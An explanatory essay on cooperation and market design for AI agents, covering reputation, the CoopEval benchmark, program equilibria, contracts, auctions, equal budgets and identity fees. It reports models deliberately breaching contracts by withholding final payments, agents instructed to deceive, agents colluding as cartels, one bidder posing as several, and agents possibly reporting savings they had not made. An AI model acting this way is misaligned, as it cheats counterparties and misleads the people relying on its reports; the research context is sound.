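Indirect reciprocity extends this to strangers. An agent helps those who have helped others, so it needs to know their reputation. Suppose agents take turns giving and receiving, with a new partner each time. Giving lowers an agent's payoff by c now but keeps its reputation good, so it receives b in the next round. If the agent values a payoff one round later at γ times the same payoff now, giving is worthwhile when γb is at least c. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove that cooperation can then be an equilibrium if the game has no known end and everyone learns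 how each agent behaved. If only the two participants know, the only equilibrium that holds at every stage is to always defect.

The threshold is again c/b, but dealings with any future partner now count toward it. If everyone in a large market knows an agent's reputation, nearly every later exchange gives the agent a reason to cooperate now, even though it rarely meets the same partner twice.

The difficulty is deciding what a reputation should record. Suppose Tom's agent has cheated several others, so Ines's agent refuses to share with it. A record that lists only actions would show that Ines's agent defected, and the next partner might punish it for punishing a cheater. Under a more careful rule, called standing, an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing. Applying this rule requires the partner's record, the records of the partner's partners,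 and so on.

### Testing the mechanisms side by side

Tewolde and colleagues compared these mechanisms in CoopEval, a benchmark with four social dilemmas. One is the prisoner's dilemma above. In its public goods game, three players have one unit each, and the pot grows by half. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore earns more by undercutting 5 with 4, then 4 with 3, until both charge 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business, which decides at the same time whether to share its returns.

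The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (counted as two models). Every model played every other. Each was instructed to maximise its own total points. The prompts left out the games' names so that models couldn't simply recall a textbook answer. Each model made 8,586 decisions.

In the repetition and reputation tests, each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, and agents could see the last three rounds. These conditions were more than enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues tested reputation with two kinds of record. One showed only the partner's past games, while the other also showed the past games of the partner's earlier partners.

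The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, for example by stating what an agent should pay or receive for each action. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the program picked the one with the most votes, breaking ties at random. With a mediator, each agent could delegate to it or act alone. A contract took effect only if all players signed it.

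The paper's theorem covers any equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual defection, and any outcome that every player prefers to it. Contracts and mediators can make the preferred outcome an equilibrium of the enlarged game, with every threat credible. Repetition can do the same if another round is likely enough, as can reputation if the records also cover earlier partners. With the shorter records, the theorem guarantees only an equilibrium that may rest on empty threats.

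The mechanisms differed widely in practice. The table shows the share of the possible welfare gain that the agents achieved, where 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the paper's average payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
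| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, and the other models rarely did. With a mechanism, the models that explained their choices mostly gave self-interested reasons for cooperating, such as maximising their own points. This matters for personal agents because the mechanisms don't require the other side's agent to have been trained to be kind.

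The contracts' biggest advantage over repetition was in the public goods game. A player can punish a free-rider in later rounds only by contributing less, which also hurts the third player, who may have done nothing wrong, while a fine affects only the free-rider. The trust game makes every mechanism look somewhat better than it is, because the total payoff depends only on whether the investor invests. An investor who gets nothing back and a business that keeps 20 dollars count the same as two players with 10 dollars each.

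The last column shows the results after Tewolde and colleagues applied 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. They couldn't do this for reputation because partners changed every round, so no pair of models had its own payoff. Selection removed the few cooperators when there was no mechanism, but with a mechanism it favoured models that identified when cooperation would raise their payoff. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started second best but fell to second worst as the models it had gained from became rarer.

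These results are more encouraging than the simulations in which users copied successful neighbours and large groups did badly. But they come from groups of two or three, and the population could only shift among six existing models, so selection could not produce an agent built to exploit the mechanism.

### Why reputation did so poorly

Reputation and repetition have the same threshold in theory, yet repetition achieved about twice as much. Part of this gap arose in the first round, before any agent had a record. Apart from the two Gemini versions, models defected 50 to 100 percent of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Their next partners saw a record of defection and usually defected too. When partners change every round, a few defectors can damage many agents' records this way.

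The models also gave little reward for good behaviour, and an agent gains nothing from a good reputation if others don't act on it. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. They mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58 percent of their explanations. Reciprocity sometimes appeared in repeated play with the same partner, but not under reputation.

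Including records of earlier partners lowered the average from 32 to 23 percent, even though the standing rule requires them. The prompts presented these records as histories nested inside other histories, and an agent had to work out who had defected against whom and whether that was justified. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied how many rounds the agents could see. With earlier partners' records included, agents achieved 54 percent of the possible gain with two rounds of history, 36 percent with three and 41 percent with four. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories badly and cite *The Memory Curse*, where one model cooperated far less when it could see more past rounds.

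Difficulty reading the records can't explain everything. Even with the simpler records, the share of the gain fell from 54 to 41 to 32 percent as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 to 90 percent, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Tewolde and colleagues have no explanation for this result.

Gossip worked much better in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. In each round, two agents met and one could give up some of its own payoff to help the other. No pair met twice. Afterwards the recipient published a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, and the other two helped in 8 and 36 percent of rounds. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning. When the game had a known end, the reasoning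 models mostly refused to help even with gossip, consistent with backward induction.

A message such as "this agent refused to help me for no reason" contains a judgement, whereas CoopEval's agents had to form their own judgements from a log. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had agreed on what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even then. The form of the record may explain only part of the difference in results, because Zhu and colleagues also gave future payoffs much more weight, let agents reflect on their experience between rounds, and tested each model separately, while CoopEval mixed strong models with weak ones.

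Gossip can also be false. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. Most models still earned more than these attackers because they compared the gossip with their own experience. An attacker with a hundred false identities would be harder to expose. Honest witnesses can also cause problems. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes work by Hilbe and colleagues on eight rules that sustain indirect reciprocity when everyone sees the same events. Some of these rules become unstable when information is private, noisy and incomplete. Two honest agents may then disagree about who is in good standing and mistake each other's justified punishments for betrayals.

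### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents, unlike people, could show each other the code that will decide what they do. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before acting. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different one.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes the simplest cooperative program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If Ines and Tom both submit it, each gets 2. If Ines changes hers in any way, Tom's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, even though the agents meet only once and nobody enforces anything. The same method supports many other outcomes. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), these are the outcomes that endless repetition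 can sustain, in which every player gets at least what it could have secured alone.

This program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other in Python. An extra space would have the same effect. The paper instead uses programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Two of them can cooperate even if their code differs, which isn't obvious, since each proof is about a program that is itself looking for a proof. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that both proofs can exist despite this circularity.

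A program could also simulate the other program and copy what it does. But if both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) treats failure to finish as, for example, defection. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids the endless chain by cooperating with a small probability ε (epsilon) without running a simulation, and otherwise simulating the other program. If both programs do this with ε = 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it.

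The programs can't be exploited for much. Suppose Tom submits this program and Ines submits one that cooperates with probability x. Tom's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. Ines's expected payoff is 1, minus x for the cost of cooperating, plus twice the probability that Tom's program cooperates:

1 − x + 2[ε + (1 − ε)x] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

If ε is below 1/2, Ines's payoff is highest at x = 1, where she gets 2. At ε = 5 percent, always defecting would give her 1.1. With three players, however, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

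Language models could make the idea practical, because they can read unfamiliar code and judge what it will do without a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. Suppose Ines's agent judges Tom's program correctly with probability a and cooperates only if it expects cooperation. By cooperating, Tom's program gives up 1 unit but raises its chance of receiving 2 units from 1 − a to a. That is worthwhile if 2(2a − 1) is greater than 1, so Ines's agent must judge correctly more than 75 percent of the time.

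The best models exceed this on a standard test. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84 percent with every name scrambled. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices. The strategies came from a public library and weren't written to mislead a reader, so accuracy on a dishonest trader's code could be lower.

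In the same study, copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and rewrote them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous version. Copies told to deceive where useful tried to exploit their opponents more often but earned little more than them. The programs inspected the opponent's code mainly in the first round and later relied on past behaviour, often using simple rules that copied what the opponent had done. Each match lasted ten moves, so ordinary reciprocity may explain much of the cooperation. The experiment is good evidence that models can write and read strategies, but weaker evidence that reading code solves a one-off dilemma.

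Personal agents are also more complex than short programs. The behavior of Ines's agent depends on her instructions, her private data and a model that its developer may keep secret. If she published all of this, a trader could look up the lowest price she would accept. Tom's agent would also have to check that the published code is the code that runs. A small module that handles only the exchange would be much easier to publish and check than the whole agent.

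### Who enforces the agreement?

CoopEval's software made the payments automatically, so no agent could sign a contract and then ignore it. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) removed that guarantee in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. Their agents played a customer or a caterer in an 11-week simulation, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. Each agent's partner was a program that kept to the contract until the agent broke it.

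Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, told to maximise their own payoff, often broke these contracts. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol breached first in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the food and its partner could no longer retaliate. As the supplier, Claude breached first in 42 percent of games, GPT in 29 percent and Gemini in 16 percent. Breaches were about as common when the contract was easy to fulfil. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, 94 percent of the customers' breaches looked deliberate, compared with 56 percent of the suppliers'.

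Breaches fell sharply, to between 3 and 13 percent of games, when Sajja and Zimmermann told agents not to breach first or that they would deal with each other again. But the agents' payoffs fell too, so a user who wants the most money has a reason to leave such an instruction out. Tom can't see what Ines told her agent, so he shouldn't rely on her having included one.

An enforcer also has to find out who broke the contract. Suppose it catches a defector with probability q, wrongly fines an honest agent with probability e, and sets the fine at f. Defecting saves 1 but raises the expected fine by (q − e)f, so the contract works only if (q − e)f is greater than 1. If the enforcer catches 80 percent of defectors and wrongly fines 10 percent of honest agents, a fine of 2 is enough. If it catches only 20 percent and wrongly fines 5 percent, the fine has to be above 6.67. An honest agent then has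 a one-in-twenty chance of losing more than six times what it gains from a successful exchange.

Contracts written as code work well for terms a computer can check, such as whether a payment or a file arrived. Checking whether a translated clause means the same as the original takes a human or a model as judge, and someone has to pay and trust that judge. Penalties also work only if the defector can pay them. An agent that holds 1 unit and owes 2 can stop replying, so the contract should collect a deposit before the exchange.

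How agents write down the terms also affects cooperation. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two copies of the same model each had to cross a board of red and blue squares. Entering a square used up a chip of its colour, and one agent held almost only red chips while the other held almost only blue. The agents could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves. Without a contract, they broke 32 percent of these promises on average, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model.

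On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract. That rose to 79 percent when the software turned their agreement into code and made the payments automatically. It fell to 46 percent when the contract was in ordinary language and another model had to interpret the negotiation transcript at every turn. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, too few to finish the game. Agents with a code contract made further deals, whereas those with an ordinary-language contract more often declined, saying that the contract already covered them. The six models that Wyse and colleagues tested are fairly old, but the newer ones that Sajja and Zimmermann tested also left gaps. They agreed on clauses for unexpected events only when the prompt suggested it.

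### Agents that misread the mechanism

A mechanism helps only agents that understand it. GPT-4o achieved 45 percent of the possible gain under contracts and 24 percent under mediation. It sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but still chose partly at random, explaining that it wanted to stay unpredictable. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114 percent under contracts, more than full cooperation pays, because other agents were paying it. A contract can therefore move money from users with weak agents to users with strong ones, as bargaining does.

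A contract can even leave an agent worse off than no contract. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point every player gets if nobody contributes. The result varied so much between the three repetitions that a few lopsided contracts may explain it. Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes too generous, and that this mostly stopped once selection had removed the occasional defectors.

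In a game called the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, for 5 points each, but a player who tries it alone does badly. This is a coordination problem, so a contract should hardly be necessary. GPT-4o averaged 3.3 points without a mechanism, 3.5 with contracts and 4.4 with repetition. Qwen3-30B averaged 3.6, 3.5 and 4.9. The contracts seem to have been too complicated to help these models, though we can't tell from the scores whether the agents misread the terms or chose bad ones.

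Stronger agents usually needed only one good proposal. In most of the games, at least one contract or mediator won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. A marketplace could help weaker agents by offering a tested standard contract, which they would only have to recognise and sign.

Even agents with perfect understanding may not cooperate, because universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism in the theorem. If Ines's agent expects Tom's to reject every contract, it loses nothing by rejecting them too. If everyone ignores gossip, nobody gains by earning a good reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a signed contract with a large enough fine removes the defection equilibrium, but the agents still have to sign it first.

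### The same tools in the hands of a cartel

These mechanisms can support cooperation that benefits no one outside the game, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use them to collude. In the earlier example of two sellers of translations, each member of the joint monopoly could gain about 3.50 dollars a day by secretly selling more. A contract with a 4-dollar fine would remove that temptation, even if the sellers didn't care about future trade. A shared pricing service could act as the mediator, charging the monopoly price if both sellers delegate to it and undercutting any seller that doesn't. Sellers could use gossip to warn each other about a rival that cuts prices, just as buyers use it to warn each other about a cheat.

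Human cartels have always struggled to enforce their agreements, because a court won't order a member to pay for breaking an illegal one. A program that holds the members' deposits can enforce the agreement without a court. Making contracts between agents cheap and automatic could therefore help cartels more than honest traders, who can already go to court over large sums.

In the same example, the monopoly costs the buyers more than three times what the two sellers gain from it, so the buyers could in principle pay the sellers $10 a day not to sign, and everyone would be better off. But a hundred buyers would have to share that payment, and each would do best by letting the other ninety-nine pay.

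## Market rules for agents: auctions, budgets and identity

Contracts and mediators change a game that agents are already playing, whereas the operator of a marketplace can choose the whole game, including who may bid, who wins and what the winner pays. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to choose such rules so that participants pursuing their own interests still produce a good result for the group. This is hard because the operator doesn't know how much each agent values each item and has to rely on what self-interested agents report.

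### Why a second-price auction rewards honest bids

Suppose Ines's office sells one overnight slot on a fast server, which is worth $10 to her. Every agent submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, a rule that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961.

Suppose a slot is worth 10 to Ines. If her agent bids 10, it wins whenever the best rival bid is below 10, and it pays that rival bid. Bidding 7 would change the result only if the best rival bid were between 7 and 10, and the agent would then lose a slot it could have won for less than 10. Bidding 13 would change the result only if the best rival bid were between 10 and 13, and Ines would then pay more than the slot is worth to her. Honest bidding is therefore weakly dominant, because the agent's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does.

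If winners paid their own bids, an honest bid would earn Ines nothing, and her agent would have to guess how far below 10 dollars it could bid and still win. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20 dollars, each does best by bidding half its value if the other does the same. The seller earns 6.67 dollars on average in both first-price and second-price auctions, but an agent gains from predicting its rivals' bids only in the first-price auction. Unlike haggling, a second-price auction therefore protects users with weaker agents.

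That protection depends on the operator. An operator that sees bids of 10 and 6 dollars can invent a third bid of 9.99 and collect almost 4 dollars more. The protection also depends on whether agents recognize that bidding honestly is their best strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two small Llama models faced the same mechanism 30 times each. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The right bidder won in all 60 trials, but a bid of 75 would have lost to a rival who valued the item at 80. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) has language models bid in ascending clock auctions as well as sealed-bid ones. An ascending clock auction makes the best strategy easier to see because the price rises step by step, and an agent only has to stay in until the price reaches its user's value.

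### When buyer and seller both have secrets

Trade is harder to organise when the seller's price limit is private as well as the buyer's. In the earlier example, Ines wanted to sell a desk to Tom. If the price depends on the limits their agents report, Ines's agent gains by overstating her minimum and Tom's gains by understating his maximum. As a result, some sales that would benefit both of them fail.

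Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the two limits are independent and their possible ranges overlap, no rule can at once complete every sale that would benefit both sides, make honesty an equilibrium, leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part, and work without a subsidy. Suppose the operator charges Tom only Ines's limit and pays Ines Tom's limit. Neither agent can then gain by lying, and every worthwhile sale happens, but if Ines's limit is 40 dollars and Tom's is 100, the operator has to put in 60 dollars. Without a subsidy, if each limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 100 dollars, the best possible rule completes a sale only when Tom's limit is at least 15 dollars above Ines's, and it captures 84 percent of the possible gain. Better agents can't raise that figure, because the theorem already assumes perfectly rational ones.

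With more traders, the loss can be much smaller. Suppose three buyers would pay up to 10, 8 and 3 dollars for a translation, and three sellers need at least 2, 7 and 8. Two trades are worthwhile, with a total gain of 9 dollars. A rule by Preston McAfee sometimes cancels the least valuable trade and uses its bids to set the prices. Here it cancels the trade between the 8-dollar buyer and the 7-dollar seller, so the remaining buyer pays 8 dollars and the remaining seller receives 7. Neither price depends on the bid of the agent that pays or receives it, so honesty is again the best strategy. Cancelling the trade loses 1 dollar of the 9-dollar gain, and the operator keeps the 1-dollar difference between the prices.

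Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes a 1993 experiment in which simulated traders bid at random but never at a loss. Their market was nearly as efficient as one with human traders. This suggests that good rules can make up for poor agents, but Aldridge warns that this holds only if the traders' errors are independent. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, as the nine agents that crowded onto one server did.

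Rules can also remove the advantage of speed. A frequent batch auction treats all orders that arrive within a short interval as simultaneous and clears them together at one price. A marketplace for contractors could collect proposals for thirty seconds before showing any of them, so faster software would gain no advantage. On stock exchanges, the drawback of batching is that no new price can form between auctions. When Taiwan's exchange switched from batches to continuous trading in 2020, liquidity and price efficiency improved for small and medium-sized companies, although individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. The case for batching is stronger in most markets that personal agents use, because the value of a plumbing job, for example, hardly changes in thirty seconds.

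### One bidder with two names

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price rule to several items. Agents report what each combination of items is worth to their users, and the operator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others get. If every bidder has only one identity, honest reporting is again weakly dominant.

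Suppose the office now sells two server slots. Each is worth 6 dollars to Ines, or 12 for both. Tom's job needs both slots, so a single slot is worth nothing to him, and the pair is worth 8 dollars. If both agents bid honestly, Ines gets both slots. Without her, Tom would have gotten the pair, which he values at 8 dollars, so she pays 8.

Suppose Ines's agent instead enters as two bidders, each offering 6 for one slot. Both win. If either were absent, Tom would get both slots, for a value of 8. With both present, the only value to anyone else is the other false bidder's 6. Each identity therefore pays 8 − 6 = 2, and Ines pays 4 in total instead of 8. If each identity bids 8, she pays nothing, because the value to everyone else is 8 whether or not that identity takes part.

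In this case only the seller loses. But if each slot were worth 3 dollars to Ines, she could still win both for nothing by using two false bidders who offer 8 dollars each. The slots would then produce 6 dollars of value instead of the 8 they were worth to Tom.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, described this fraud when bidders committed it mainly by using a second email address. They proved that no auction for combinations of items can always find the best allocation and also make false names useless. Ordinary second-price auctions for one item are safe, since a bidder who adds a bid can only raise the price it pays. VCG auctions are also safe if the items are substitutes for everyone, such as identical computing hours that are each worth less than the one before. The danger arises when rivals, like Tom, need several items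 together. Personal agents will often have such needs, for example when they book a flight and a hotel room for the same trip.

Splitting a bid can also leave the bidder worse off. The table compares Ines's payment when Tom wants both slots with her payment when he wants only one.

| Tom's bid | Ines bids honestly | Two names, 6 each | Two names, 8 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for the pair only | 8 | 4 | 0 |
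| 4 for a single slot | 4 | 8 | 8 |

If Ines doesn't know which bid to expect, posing as two bidders who offer 8 each lowers her expected payment only if the chance that Tom wants a single slot is below 2/3. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) proves that when two bidders each want either one item or the pair, honest bidding is an equilibrium for any distribution of values if the chance that a bidder wants only one item is at least 2/3. With three or more bidders, no single threshold works for every distribution. An agent that has watched a hundred similar auctions may also know quite well what its rivals want, which makes the fraud less risky.

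Operators can choose rules that make false names useless, but such rules waste value. The office could sell the two slots only as a pair, in a second-price auction. If two strangers each valued one slot at 6, Tom would win the pair and the sale would produce a value of 8, while selling the slots separately would have produced 12. Gafni and colleagues cite a result that, under reasonable conditions, an auction of m items that is safe from false names can guarantee no more than 2/(m + 1) of the best possible welfare, or 20 percent for nine items.

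In 2002, a person posing as ten bidders had to run ten accounts, but one program can now start ten agents for almost nothing, and each can answer questions and bid on its own schedule like a real customer's agent. A marketplace that sells combinations of items therefore can't assume that bids are honest just because its auction is strategy-proof in theory. It also needs some way to tell how many users the agents represent.

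### Equal budgets and separate currencies

An auction gives things to those who will pay most for them, which favours the rich. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, considers markets in which all users start with the same amount of a special currency. It classifies agent economies by whether they emerge on their own as people adopt agents or somebody designs them, and by how permeable they are, meaning how freely money and shocks pass between them and the human economy.

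Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and highly permeable economy unless somebody intervenes. Agents that pay with dollar-pegged tokens on the open web fit that description. A failure among agents could spread faster than people can react, as in the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading made share prices collapse within minutes. A separate currency would slow the contagion. But a completely sealed economy would be useless, because users want agents to book real flights and hotel rooms. No single company or government controls how permeable the economy is, so sealing it is a collective action problem.

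The idea of equal budgets comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose an office has ten hours of computing by day and ten by night, and Ines and Tom get 100 credits each. Ines values a night hour at 3 and a day hour at 1, and Tom values them the other way round. At a price of 10 credits an hour, Ines's agent buys all the night hours and Tom's buys all the day hours, so each user gets a value of 30. Each would have got 20 if the office had given them half of the day hours and half of the night hours. The result also passes Dworkin's envy test, under which nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Each user would get only 10 from the other's hours.

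Equal budgets don't make agents equally capable, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone in Project Deal had the same budget, and the stronger model still got better prices. An auction with a fixed rule leaves less room for bargaining skill than haggling does. But a better agent will still get more done with the same ten hours of computing, and the envy test doesn't measure that difference. People without agents get nothing unless someone represents them separately.

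Credits also change the incentives in a second-price auction. With dollars, honest bidding was best because Ines could spend whatever she saved on something else. If credits expire tonight and buy nothing but one slot, her agent should bid all of them, however little she needs the slot. To keep honest bidding best, credits have to last for a while and buy several things. But if users can keep them forever, hoarding can drain credits from the market, as in the model of the AI seller. A compromise would be to issue new credits regularly and limit how many users can save.

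Tomašev and colleagues also propose mission economies, in which agents earn currency for progress towards a collective goal. They suggest trials on limited problems, such as running a university campus's energy grid or allocating water in a farming district. They note that mission-led policy among humans has been criticised because governments may define the mission too simply, favour particular companies, or harm one goal while pursuing another. With agents, the measure of success is another weak point. Paying agents for reported energy savings could lead them to report savings they had not made, much as paying for any answer in the simulated arithmetic market produced mostly wrong ones.

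### Agents that earn the right to act

In a market with an internal currency, an agent's wealth can also determine whether it gets work. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of agents that solve problems step by step. The agents on a team ran on the same language model but had different instructions. At each step, every agent that judged itself able to help entered an auction. The highest bidder acted and paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it. The agent that finished the task collected the reward.

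Suppose a planner bids 3, then an executor bids 5, then a checker bids 7, and the solution earns a reward of 10. The planner pays 3 to the system and receives 5 from the executor, who receives 7 from the checker, so the planner and the executor each make a profit of 2. The checker collects the 10. If the solution fails, the checker loses 7, but the planner and the executor still make their profits. After enough failures the checker goes bankrupt, and the executor can no longer find a buyer for its work. Rewards and losses therefore pass back along the chain without anyone having to judge each agent's contribution.

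Agents also paid rent between tasks. When an agent's wealth fell below zero, the system replaced it with a new agent that had corrected instructions. Rich agents produced altered copies of themselves. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) quotes Yilun Du, the study's senior author, as saying that prices teach agents to act only where they have the strongest advantage. This describes the effect on the population better than the behaviour of any single agent, because each agent's bid was fixed when it joined. A newcomer bid slightly more than its strongest competitor at its first opportunity, so the system was certain to try it once.

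The best-known result is on mathematics problems, where a team of Llama 3.1 8B agents, each limited to short outputs, improved from 15.9 to 57.0 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for a single agent without such limits. But 57.0 was the best run, and the average was 43.9, so a typical team did worse than the single agent. The evidence is better on financial research, where the average team scored 52.5 percent and a single agent with all the tools scored 45. The teams averaged 48.0 percent without the auction, but only 26.0 without corrected replacements for bankrupt agents. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from replacing bankrupt agents with corrected ones rather than from using bids to choose who acts.

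Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with access to every tool. It multiplied briefly, then fell back to one copy while the specialists spread, so broad access didn't lead to a monopoly. The teams had only 10 to 17 agents, all working for the same experimenters on the same task, so no agent had a reason to misreport what a job was worth or create a second identity to collect more payments. The experiment supports using prices to manage a team, but it doesn't test whether they work between users whose interests conflict.

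### Cheaper transactions and more of them

Another problem for markets between users is that agents make it almost free to take part. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that much of the economy's structure depends on transaction costs, such as the effort of finding prices, negotiating and checking that others keep their promises. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to reduce these costs dramatically, but they also expect congestion and deliberately confusing prices.

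Their most interesting hope is that agents will make practical some market designs that have been too laborious for people. One is deferred acceptance, in which job applicants first apply to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps its best applicants and rejects the others, who apply to the next employer on their lists. This continues until every applicant has a place or has reached the end of their list. No applicant can gain by lying about their ranking, and no applicant and employer end up preferring each other to the matches they have. Few people would rank as many employers as this requires, but an agent could draw up the ranking from a conversation. Agents could also ask awkward questions, such as ones about parental leave, without revealing who wants to know.

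Congestion comes from the same savings. Suppose an employer spends 2 dollars reading an application that an agent can write and send for a cent. The agent should apply wherever its user's expected benefit exceeds a cent, even though each application uses up more than 2 dollars of resources. If every applicant's agent does this, the employer can no longer find the good candidates, and everyone would be better off with fewer applications. An application fee of 2 dollars would remove this social dilemma by making applicants bear the cost they impose. Shahidi and colleagues expect more such charges, including fees for posting on social media. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge agents for visits. But a fee keeps out some people who can't afford it, which is one argument for equal budgets or for refunding applicants who get an interview.

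Easier search may not lower prices either. Many economists expected the internet to make prices for the same product converge, but they largely didn't. Sellers facing agents that compare every offer may make their pricing more complicated, or use what the agents reveal about their users to charge each user differently.

Another worry is who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, distinguish agents that users bring along from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's own agent has better access to data and tools, but it may steer customers towards the products that earn the platform most. Platforms can also block or slow down outside agents. A dominant platform is a self-interested player too, although mechanism design usually assumes that whoever writes the rules wants the market to work well for its participants. If users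 can't take their agents and records elsewhere, the platform has little reason to choose the second-price auction over a rule that favours its own agent.

### Paying for an identity

Fees and fair budgets both fail if one user can pose as several. Suppose Ines and Tom share an economy in which every identity gets the same budget. If Ines adds one false identity, she controls two-thirds of the money. *Moltbook and the AI Alignment Problem*, a post written after scammers overran the message board, considers several remedies. Making a human legally responsible for every action would let existing law apply, but it wouldn't scale because agents are supposed to save human attention. Testing whether a newcomer is a capable agent wouldn't work either, since a spammer can use a capable model to pass the test and a cheap program to send the spam.

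The post's more promising idea is to charge for identities. It suggests a fee higher than the cost of the software that checks for misbehaviour, so that attackers can't exhaust the defenders. That would pay for the checks, but it would deter attackers only if the fee also exceeded what a false identity can earn before someone catches it. In the server auction, a second name saved Ines 4 dollars. A monthly fee of 8 dollars would stop her if she entered one such auction a month but not if she entered three. According to the post, many bots already make more than 8 dollars a month. A higher fee would also fall on honest users who trade rarely. A deposit that the operator returns after a year of good behaviour would cost them less, provided the operator can recognise bad behaviour. False bids are hard to recognise because each looks like an ordinary offer.

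For agents that could do serious damage, the post proposes compulsory insurance. A contract would define the harms, each agent would need a policy that covers them, and insurers would compete on price. Suppose a careless agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing 20,000 dollars of damage, and a careful agent has a 0.01 percent chance. The expected costs are 200 and 2 dollars. An insurer that can tell them apart will charge more for careless agents, and users will choose careful ones. If it can't, and half the agents are careless, it has to charge everyone at least 101 dollars. Users of careful agents may then drop their insurance if they can, which is the lemons problem again. Compulsory insurance prevents this, but makes them subsidize the users of careless agents.

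According to the post, the scheme needs an insurer significantly more intelligent than the agent, and someone still has to solve the ordinary alignment problem. The first condition seems too strong for everyday trade. Insurers cover surgeons without being better at surgery, because they have records of past claims. But new models have no such records, and a flaw in a popular model could make thousands of agents cause damage in the same week. An insurer that had assumed accidents would be independent couldn't pay for that damage. Insurance therefore suits familiar harms with an obvious victim, such as a lost deposit or a deleted file, much better than it suits the post's example of agents that terraform a planet.

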